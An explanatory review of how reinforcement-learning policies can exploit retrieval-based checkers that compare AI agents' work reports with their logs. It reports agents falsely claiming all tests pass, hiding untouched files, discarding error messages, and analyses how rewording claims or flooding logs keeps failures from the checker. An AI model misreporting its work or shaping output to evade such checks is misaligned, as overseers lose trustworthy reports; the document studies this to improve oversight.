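# How policies learn to exploit retrieval-based claim checkers during reinforcement learning

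## How an agent's report is checked against its log and turned into a reward

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It opens files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. When it stops, it writes a report, which is a short account of what it did and what resulted. The software around the model records every message, tool call and tool output in a log. A claim checker is a program that splits the report into single statements, searches the log for evidence on each, and returns a verdict.

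A developer can turn the checker's verdicts into a score and reward the agent for claims that pass the check, in the hope that it learns to report accurately. But the checker's mistakes also affect the score, so the agent learns from them too. No published training run appears to use exactly this arrangement on agent logs. The closest is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded a model for answers in which a checker found no contradiction with retrieved web documents. Evidence on the rest of the arrangement comes from checkers that graded text without the grades being used for training, and from studies of agents already in use.

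In an invented example, a coding agent repairs a payment module and leaves a log of 2,000 passages. One passage, the output of the last test run, shows 3 of 212 tests failing. The agent's report reads: "Fixed the refund rounding error, added a regression test, updated the changelog and ran the full suite. All tests pass." The log is longer than most, but the false claim is ordinary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions, with a median of 59 tool calls per session and four claims per report. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and had never started a test runner.

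### How often reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of unfaithful reports. The study used 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded in their own repositories. One author compared each report with the record of the work before it, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. Claims that the record could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so some false claims may have been missed. The paper presents the figure as a description of its sample.

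To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate collection of 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded that it was false. The categories' shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passes 225 tests, pushes a branch and reports "Done", but the pull request tracks a different branch |
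| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items where the directory holds ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent names one component as the cause of silent audio, though no observation had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports production "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health result for an older version |

Falsehoods that users noticed are overrepresented in the collection, so the actual mix of falsehoods may differ. In these cases, the false claim comes with a lot of real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the service was healthy. In another case, the agent reported "All clean" after filtering a linter's output down to one harmless line. A checker that searches such a log for support will find something close to it, which makes these claims harder to catch than pure invention.

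Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the same tendency under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service or vetting a set of proofs, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped the review. The files fit in every model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the agents could have read them all. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent, yet agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

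Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in a report that explicitly claimed a complete review, and another 27.5% in a report that didn't mention the gap. Fewer than one in five admitted it. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The five scenarios were built to demand thoroughness, so, as the authors warn, these figures don't give a rate for agent work in general.

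The errors also tend to overstate how much the agent completed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

All of these are observations of fully trained models in use. They indicate how much false reporting a claim checker would encounter at the start of training, but not what effect training on its verdicts would have.

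### How a score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing actions and words. The trainer samples several runs of the policy on a task, and a scoring program grades each run. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words and actions in higher-scored runs more likely and those in lower-scored runs less likely, and repeats this over thousands of tasks.

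Chen and colleagues used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares runs of the same task. Each run's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs of the payment repair earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update pushes the policy towards what the first two runs had in common. Another term penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting model.

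The reward is the number the checker returned (the checker reward), whether or not the claims are true, so a wrongly accepted claim changes the parameters exactly as a rightly accepted one does. Only differences in reward within a group matter. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, points out that a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient, so the policy learns nothing from it. If all four reports say that the tests pass and the checker accepts all four, that group does not discourage the policy from saying so.

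### Cutting up the log and the report

The checker first cuts the log into passages short enough to search. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing coding-agent sessions that sorts a transcript into visible messages, tool calls with their results, session settings, and start-and-stop events, and keeps each command together with its output. A cruder checker cuts the log after a fixed number of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chen and colleagues cut their web documents into pieces of 512 tokens for their main method and 256 for a baseline that checked claims one at a time.

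The first error can occur when the log is split into passages. A test runner may print the names of the failing tests, then pages of diagnostics, then a summary line. A cut in the wrong place leaves "3 failed, 209 passed" in a passage without the command that produced it or the version of the code it tested. A reader who sees only that passage could assume the failures came from an earlier run and that the agent had since fixed them. This is more a prediction from how the parts work than a failure measured in agent logs.

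Next, a language model rewrites the report as atomic claims, statements that a checker can assess one by one. The payment report yields five: the agent fixed the rounding error, it added a regression test, it updated the changelog, it ran the full suite, and all tests pass. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to FActScore, which in 2023 split a text into atomic facts and measured the share that a reliable source supported. Later, SAFE added web search, and VeriScore left out unverifiable statements.

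Extraction loses some claims. Zheng and colleagues compared the claims that various systems extracted from long factual answers with a reference list, using F1 scores, which penalize both missed and superfluous claims. The best system scored about 81%, and FActScore's own method scored 59%. In the payment report, an extractor could merge the last two claims into "the agent ran the full test suite", which is true, and the false part would be dropped before anyone looked for evidence.

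How a claim can be checked also depends on what kind of claim it is. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from real reports, 62.7% asserted an action, 32.0% an outcome and 5.3% that the agent had not done something. An action such as editing a file leaves a tool call in the log. Checking an outcome such as "all tests pass" requires a separate entry showing that the outcome was verified, which the log may not contain.

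A checker of this kind also cannot catch omissions. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, 65.9% of Grok 4.6's incomplete reviews neither claimed full coverage nor disclosed the gap, so an extractor would find no statement about coverage in them to check. Only 9.8% explicitly and falsely claimed full coverage.

### Why the checker searches instead of reading everything

Giving the judge the whole log with each report would be simpler but could slow training. At 256 tokens a passage, the payment log is 512,000 tokens long. That would fit in the largest current context windows, which *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) puts at a million tokens, but a training run scores many reports at every step, and the judge would have to process about half a million tokens for each one. Chen and colleagues worked with far less text per answer and still found that retrieval and checking could easily become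 the bottleneck of training. Judging each answer in one pass, without splitting it into claims, made their checker two to four times faster than the claim-by-claim baseline.

Accuracy is the other reason usually given for retrieving parts of a log instead of reading all of it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for structuring agent programs, distinguishes a hard limit, where the history no longer fits into the context window, from a soft limit, well before that, where reasoning degrades. How much it degrades depends on the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses to a long text. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a small model, was 78.0% at 4,000 tokens, about 20 points lower at 8,000, and 44.4% at 64,000, though the last figure rests on nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed at roughly 81% throughout. So a trainer who can afford a strong judge has less reason to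 worry about length than the usual argument suggests, and retrieves mainly because reading everything costs too much.

Searching a long record instead of reading it in full saves money. Dou and colleagues built an agent that searches long legal case files for the facts on a checklist. It used at least 36% fewer tokens than methods that read the files in full, with competitive accuracy. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier for agent runs that likewise keeps the full log outside the model's context and fetches parts of it by query.

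The checker loses the guarantee that the decisive passage reaches the judge, and the log is little help in finding that passage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent records, points out that a log can show that a tool call took place without showing which output supported a given claim. An automatic checker relies on its retriever to find that connection.

### Keyword search and embedding search

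The retriever takes one claim as its query, scores all 2,000 passages for relevance and keeps the k best, where k is a small number. Chen and colleagues used k = 4 in their claim-by-claim baseline. With that setting, the judge of the payment report would read 0.2% of the log. Two scoring methods are common, and *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes both briefly.

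Keyword search counts shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage this score:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄) )

The sum runs over the words t of the claim. IDF(t) is large for words that are rare in the log, f(t) is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and L̄ is the average passage length. The designer sets the constants k₁ and b. A rare shared word counts for more than a common one, each repetition adds less than the last, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches.

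Embedding search ranks passages by roughly how close their meaning is to the claim's. A neural network turns the claim and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the claim's. A passage can therefore rank high even if it shares no words with the claim.

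Rewording a query can change how well both BM25 and embedding search perform. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on finding which files a code change had edited, given a description of the change. With one description of a change to the pandas library, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. With another description of the same change, which contained the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked it first. Fusing the two rankings beat either alone, including on 539 queries held out for a final test. But no method tested could predict which retriever would do better on a given query, and no pipeline scored above 0.7 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect.

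They searched source files, but the same weakness applies to an agent's log. If the query is "all tests pass", the summary line "3 failed, 209 passed" shares no exact word with it, unless the designer has reduced "passed" and "pass" to a common stem. The agent's own note "now I'll make sure all tests pass" shares every word. Embedding search would match the summary line because it concerns test results, but it would also match the output of every earlier test run, and a long repair may contain dozens. If the passage with the three failures ranks fifth and k is four, the judge never receives it.

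### Judging the claim and adding up the verdicts

The judge, normally another language model, receives the claim and the k passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. The checker needs a default rule for scoring claims left open. Many judges return a number instead of one of these three labels. *FARCA* (2026), a method for training models on factual accuracy, takes a support score h between 0 and 1 and converts it to 2h − 1, so full support earns +1 and no support earns −1.

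Judges also make mistakes, and the known mistakes tend towards accepting unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues found that existing search-based verifiers passed between 38% and 64% of the claims marked as unsupported by the reference labels on their first benchmark. Those verifiers checked claims in factual answers against the web, but a study of agent logs found the same tendency. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether a session's log supported a claim, then coded 99 of those decisions by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model called 67% of the claims supported, and the human coder 36%. In 37 cases the model called a claim supported when the human coder did not, and in seven cases the reverse happened.

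More specific instructions make detection much more accurate. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using their four categories to tell the model what to look for. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. It scored 93.06% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, while the same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The gain came mostly from catching more of the unfaithful claims, 86.98% instead of 59.71%, though FaithDetector still missed about one in eight. It also had the complete record before the report, whereas a retrieval-based checker has a handful of passages, and the agents that wrote the reports had never trained against it.

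Last, the checker combines its verdicts into one number. FActScore and the methods that follow it use the fraction of claims supported. The alternative is all-or-nothing scoring. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a rule that accepts a sentence only if every claim in it reaches a set threshold. Chen and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if the judge found no contradiction in it and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, so training on an imperfect retrieval-based checker can improve accuracy, at least for factual answers.

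For the payment report, suppose the checker handles the four true claims correctly. If it also catches the false one, the report earns 0.8 under the fractional rule and 0 under all-or-nothing. If it misses the false claim, the report earns 1 under either rule. The checker catches the false claim only if every stage works. Suppose, using made-up but not pessimistic figures, that extraction keeps the claim intact 95% of the time, the retriever then delivers the failing test output 70% of the time, and the judge reads that output correctly 90% of the time. The checker then catches the false claim in about 60% of runs. In the other 40%, the policy gets the full reward even though the test suite had three failures.

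## What counts as exploiting the checker

A policy exploits the checker when it changes in a way that raises the checker reward while the true reward falls. The true reward is the score the same reports would get from a checker that made no mistakes. A checker mistake, such as accepting "All tests pass" for a suite with three failures, isn't enough on its own to show exploitation. Detecting exploitation requires tracking the average of both rewards over training. The trainer already has the average checker reward, but someone has to estimate the average true reward, for instance by comparing a sample of reports with their full logs.

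Suppose, with invented figures, that scoring is all-or-nothing and the checker never rejects an accurate report. Early in training, it accepts 60 of every 100 reports, of which 50 are accurate and 10 contain a false claim. Later it accepts 85, of which 45 are accurate and 40 contain a false claim. This is exploitation, because the checker reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.85 while the true reward has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. If 55 of the 85 had been accurate and 30 had contained a false claim, the true reward would have risen to 0.55. That would not be exploitation, even though the checker accepted three times as many false reports as before.

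Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens in models that train on the verdicts of an automatic answer checker, building on a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). A training run then contains a stretch in which the reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

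p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones. The right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises.

They also produced the effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct. The model did exploit the checker in training, but this checker was far cruder than one that searches a log, and the model had already seen demonstrations of wrong answers that would pass.

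The checker reward alone can't reveal the problem. Moya and colleagues proved that the complete training record, with every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, looks statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Their proof, like the formula above, assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. A claim checker also rejects true claims when the retriever misses the evidence for them, so a rising checker reward is even harder to interpret. The policy may only have learned to phrase true claims so that the retriever can find the evidence more easily.

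### Mistakes, unused errors and lies

An agent can write a false report because it misread its own evidence. For example, it may run the tests in the wrong directory, get a clean result and report that the suite passes. Such honest mistakes presumably account for some of the false reports that Yang and colleagues counted in everyday coding sessions. They are part of the baseline error rate before training. If the checker accepts them and training makes them more common, they count as exploitation, even though they began as honest mistakes.

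A policy exploits a checker only if it moves towards reports that the checker scores too generously. A checker can make errors without this happening. The judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested was far more lenient than a human coder, but no policy was training on its verdicts. Even during training, an error that raises every reward in a group equally gives the policy nothing to learn from, and random errors don't favour any particular wording.

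Reports can also improve while the checker over-scores them, as in the example with 55 accurate reports. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of one-step decisions, in which they set the initial share of wrong answers among the accepted ones. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so a developer who measured correctness only at the start and the end could miss when training began to do harm. The fall in false claims that Chen and colleagues achieved is also an improvement, even though their checker was imperfect.

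Exploitation, as defined here, does not require deliberate deception. The training update makes the words of a high-scoring report more likely whether the model misread a log, picked up a phrase that happened to score well, or represented the claim as false and made it anyway. The two measurements don't depend on intent either. When a model with half a billion parameters copies a hint, for example, we can see that its checker failed without deciding whether the model meant to mislead. A deliberate lie that the checker catches lowers the checker reward, so it is not exploitation.

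A developer can establish that a policy has exploited the checker without knowing whether the policy represents how the checker works. That distinction matters for predicting what the policy will do later. A policy that represents how the checker works might find a new gap after the developer closes the old one, while a policy that has drifted into using a rewarded phrase might not.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the run

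*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the evaluator can't see everything. In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs and the trainer fits a reward to their choices. The agent in the model sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief, which is a set of probabilities over what might have happened. The evaluator prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief, and chooses it more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the agent to produce runs that look good to the evaluator.

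For a single run, let G be its true value and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging over all the runs a policy produces gives an average for each error, along with the policy's true value J and its apparent value J_obs. The two failures are defined by comparison with a reference policy:

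- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

In overjustification, the evaluator is better informed, but the information isn't worth what the policy gives up to provide it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

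Their main result about these failures, Theorem 4.5, applies when each state of the environment always produces the same observation. It covers cases where RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, selects a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

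The proof is short. On every run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so the averages satisfy

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since E⁺ − E⁻ equals J_obs − J, the selected policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

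The same argument applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, which is what exploitation means. So every case of exploitation involves at least one of these failures. Deceptive inflation can also occur without exploitation, because it doesn't require the true value to fall. In the example with 55 accurate reports, average overestimation rises from 0.10 to 0.30 along with the checker reward. This is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, even though the reports have become more accurate.

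### Discarding the error messages

In the first example, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, install CUDA, a software package that depends on the drivers, with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator sees only the output. A successful CUDA installation appears there with either command. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure, and the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the hidden failure.

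Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r. The table shows the average value of each choice, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas, when the installation succeeds half the time and r is 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value, p_hide = 0.5 | Apparent value, p_hide = 0.9 |
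|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Logging errors is truly best. An evaluator who thinks a silent log is as likely as not to hide a failure still prefers the agent that discards them, and RLHF trains the agent to do so. This is deceptive inflation. A visible failure costs the agent 5 points in the evaluator's eyes, while a silent one costs p_hide × (5 + r), so hiding pays whenever

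p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r at 1, the agent does better by logging errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If the evaluator disliked concealment more, with r at 5, that threshold would fall to 50%.

A suspicious evaluator can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator with p_hide at 0.9 values stopping at −4.4, because the silence looks like a cover-up, and a logged attempt at −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. The true value drops from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. When the chance of success is below one in three, RLHF never selects stopping, whatever the value of p_hide.

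### Logging more than anyone needs

In the second example, by contrast, silence can mean success. An agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy installs silently and logs only errors. A verbose option prints a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either installed it with the default settings or skipped it, and the evaluator assigns probability p_default to the agent having installed it successfully.

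A quiet success is worth 5 points, a visible failure costs 1, and verbose output after a success costs r. With a 50% chance of success and r at 1, the values, not counting Python, are:

| After installing Python, the agent | True value | Apparent value, p_default = 0.9 | Apparent value, p_default = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
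| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives an agent most of the credit for installing NumPy even if it never tried. A distrustful evaluator pushes the agent into verbose logging. With these numbers, the agent switches between skipping the install and verbose logging at p_default = 0.3. Installing with default logging is actually the best option, but it never gets the highest score because it looks the same as skipping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

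Lang and colleagues checked both examples by training simulated agents on the choices of a synthetic evaluator. They varied the penalties and the beliefs, and the learned behaviour switched where the formulas predicted, except in four settings in the NumPy example. The result confirms the mathematics in a toy world with a handful of states and no language model.

### From a person with beliefs to a retriever and a judge

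The arithmetic behind the theorem requires only a score and a true value for each run, so it also applies to a claim checker. Replacing J_obs with the checker reward and J with the true reward gives the same division into two failures. The steps about fitting a reward to human choices are unnecessary here, because the trainer maximises the checker's score directly.

Fixed beliefs are, if anything, a more realistic assumption for a checker than for a person. Someone misled by three silent failures would start to distrust silent logs, but a checker that stays the same throughout training would keep scoring them the same way. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would score it correctly on average, even without any observations. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the gap between J_obs and J depends on a mismatch between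 the evaluator's beliefs and the policy. A developer who tunes a checker on reports from the untrained model can end up with the same mismatch after a few thousand policy updates.

Most checkers apply a default rule to unresolved claims instead of assigning probabilities to what an empty log might mean. If the rule passes every claim that no evidence contradicts, the checker acts like the evaluator who sees no NumPy output and assumes success. A checker that fails every unsupported claim acts like the distrustful evaluator, and may teach the agent to produce unnecessary evidence.

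Whether that extra evidence counts as a loss depends on what the true reward covers. Lang and colleagues' true reward covers the whole task, so wasted output lowers it. If the true reward measures only the report's accuracy, an agent can rerun a passing test suite five times to leave a clean result in the log without lowering that reward, though the reruns add running time and computing costs. A developer who wants to detect overjustification therefore needs to measure the work as well as the report.

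The model's assumption that observations depend only on the state of the environment is the one that fits claim checkers worst. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that describe their own results, such as one that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. A claim checker evaluates this kind of system. The agent writes the report, and its wording helps determine which passages reach the judge. The agent had to run a different command to hide the CUDA failure, but it may only need to reword a sentence to keep a failed test from reaching the judge.

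The theorem still holds formally if we treat the report and the log as part of the environment's state, provided the retriever always returns the same passages for the same claim and log. But the simple thresholds no longer apply, because in the installation examples one number describes how the evaluator interprets one kind of silence, while a claim checker can respond differently to every claim and every way of phrasing it.

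The claim checker has one advantage over Lang and colleagues' evaluator, because an agent's log contains its commands as well as their output. The judge can therefore read the instruction to discard error messages, but only if the retriever returns that passage for the claim "CUDA is installed". No published run has tested this, and both deceptive inflation and overjustification remain predictions for policies trained on checked reports of agent work.

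### Unearned passes and other hard cases

Auditors often have finished runs and no record of how the policy changed during training, so they need a different test. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 agent runs that had received full credit from automatic graders in five benchmark suites. They labelled a pass "unearned" if it did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. To count an unearned pass as reward hacking, which they call a violation, they required direct evidence of three things:

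- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act was deceptive in itself.
- **Grade relevance:** the act affected the grading or the submitted answer, or was meant to.

In one violation, the agent had been given the first six characters of the correct answer. It invented a constant that happened to produce a result with those characters and submitted that result. In another run, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the task called for an existing one. Luo and colleagues judged that the run had not earned its pass and attributed the pass to a weak grader.

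A third case is more relevant to claim checkers. An agent fetched a web page about works of art but received only an opening fragment, with no list entries. It then reported that an item was "#17 on the Artistro list", added that "The article states it directly", and supplied a gallery number that appeared nowhere in the text. Luo and colleagues thought the agent had probably made these details up, but they didn't call it reward hacking because nothing showed that the claims were aimed at a weakness in the grading or had caused the pass.

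That caution makes sense for deciding whether to blame the agent or the grader, but it would hide a lot from someone training a policy. Across all tasks, the audit recorded 196 with violations and 117 with unearned passes that did not meet the standard for a violation. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex had 2 violations in 104 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol had 71. Counting every unearned pass raises the figures to 31 and 73. The audit did not run the models under equal conditions, so the difference between them is only descriptive, but its size clearly depends on the definition. Labelling also takes judgement. Two authors independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on the three-way label in 31.

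As defined here, a policy is exploiting the checker if the checker accepts its false claims, and those claims become more common during training while the reports become less accurate overall. The invented gallery number is a false claim, but a single run isn't enough to tell whether it is also exploitation. An audit of trained models can't show exploitation either, because it has no earlier version of the same policy to compare them with.

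The same applies to verbose output. Suppose an agent turns on detailed logging to find a bug, and the extra lines push a failed test out of the passages that the retriever returns, so the checker accepts a false report. The logging may have been sensible and may even have helped the agent fix other faults. It becomes exploitation (flooding the log) if training makes the policy log more because doing so gets false reports accepted. To tell which happened, a developer can remove the extra output, check the same reports again and see how many verdicts change. If none change, the checker reward creates no incentive for the extra logging.

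A true claim can also pass based on the wrong passage. Suppose all the tests do pass at the end of the payment repair, but the retriever returns a passing result from before the last edit. The judge correctly accepts the claim, so the checker has not over-scored anything and this is not exploitation. But if the report cites the old result as proof, it also makes a false claim about what that result establishes.

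Even when the report cites nothing, the correct verdict can teach the policy something harmful. The update makes the policy more likely to repeat the wording that retrieved the old result. In a later run where the last edit has broken a test, that wording may retrieve a similar result.

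## Why training favours reports the checker cannot refute

Training on a claim checker can favour false reports even if the policy has no idea that a checker exists. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The checker makes errors.
2. Its errors depend on things the policy controls, such as the wording of a claim.
3. The policy sometimes writes reports that benefit from those errors.
4. Training makes such reports more common.

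If all four premises hold, training removes the false claims that the checker refutes and keeps the ones it can't. No published study has tested the whole argument on agent reports. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checkers and found none that trained a model against a checker of agent work. Researchers have tested the premises separately, mostly on mathematics problems, and each one fails under some conditions.

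### What a false claim earns

In the payment repair, three tests still fail when the agent writes its report. It can claim that all tests pass, or it can admit the failures. Suppose the default rule accepts every claim that the checker finds no evidence against. The false claim then earns 1 unless the retriever returns the failing test output and the judge reads it correctly. Let q now stand for the probability that the retriever returns that output, and d for the probability that the judge then reads it correctly. On average, the false claim earns

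1 − qd

With q = 0.6 and d = 0.9, that is 0.46. If q falls to 0.2, the same claim earns 0.82, even though the judge is as good as before.

Let h be the reward for admitting the failures. The false claim pays better on average whenever h is below 1 − qd:

| Reward for the admission (h) | Better paid when q = 0.6 | Better paid when q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | False claim | False claim |
| Between 0.46 and 0.82 | Admission | False claim |
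| Above 0.82 | Admission | Admission |

An admission that three tests fail is a true claim, so a reward for accuracy alone would put h close to 1, and lying wouldn't earn more. But h drops if the designer also rewards finished work and counts a claim of success as finished work whenever the checker accepts it.

In the middle row, an admission earns more than a false claim whose evidence is easy to find and less than one whose evidence is hard to find. Suppose h is 0.6 and the policy starts with 70% admissions, 25% false claims with q = 0.6, and 5% false claims with q = 0.2. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of report changes in proportion to its current size and to its reward minus the average reward. A perfect checker would give every admission 0.6 and every false claim 0.

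| | Start | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 70% | 73% | 58% |
| False claims, often refuted | 25% | 17% | 5% |
| False claims, rarely refuted | 5% | 10% | 37% |
| Checker reward | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| True reward | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

False claims first fall from 30% of reports to 27%, because the checker removes the ones it can catch. They then rise to 42%, and by that point nearly all of them are hard to refute. A developer who measured the true reward only in the early phase would conclude that the checker was working.

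The simple model leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can favour the false claim even when its average reward is lower. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, seven report the failures and receive a reward of 0.9 each, and one makes the false claim with q = 0.2. The false claim's advantage is √7 (about +2.65) if it passes and −2.65 if the checker catches it. These advantages are the same size for any h between 0 and 1, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. The claim passes 82% of the time, so its average advantage is about +1.7, even though its average reward is 0.82, less than the 0.9 for reporting the failures. Rewards in real groups would vary more, which would weaken the effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

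### Whether better judges remove the problem

Today's checkers make errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. A sceptic could argue that such errors are a temporary defect of weak judges.

Good evidence supports that reply. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave judges 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". One judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted the bracket as correct on 63% of problems. A recent judge with 27 billion parameters accepted only two of the 14 answers, and neither on more than 1.5% of problems. Specialisation also helps. xVerify, a small model built specifically to check answers, accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy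 exploited it in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, with judges that score answers against a list of criteria, a stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

A better judge raises only d, though, and the false claim's reward also depends on q. When q is 0.6, a judge that never misreads anything lowers that reward from 0.46 to 0.40. When q is 0.2, the reward falls only from 0.82 to 0.80. The mathematics judges always received the whole answer, whereas the judge in a claim checker can't use a passage that retrieval misses.

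A checker's high accuracy before training may not last either. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison was between different models, not stages of one model's training, so a decline during training is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Random and systematic errors

Several studies suggest that errors in the reward do little harm, though tolerance varies by model. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups left a model's best score within two points of a run with clean rewards. In another study they cover, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test even though the trainer reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B,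 however, collapsed when the trainer reversed 30%.

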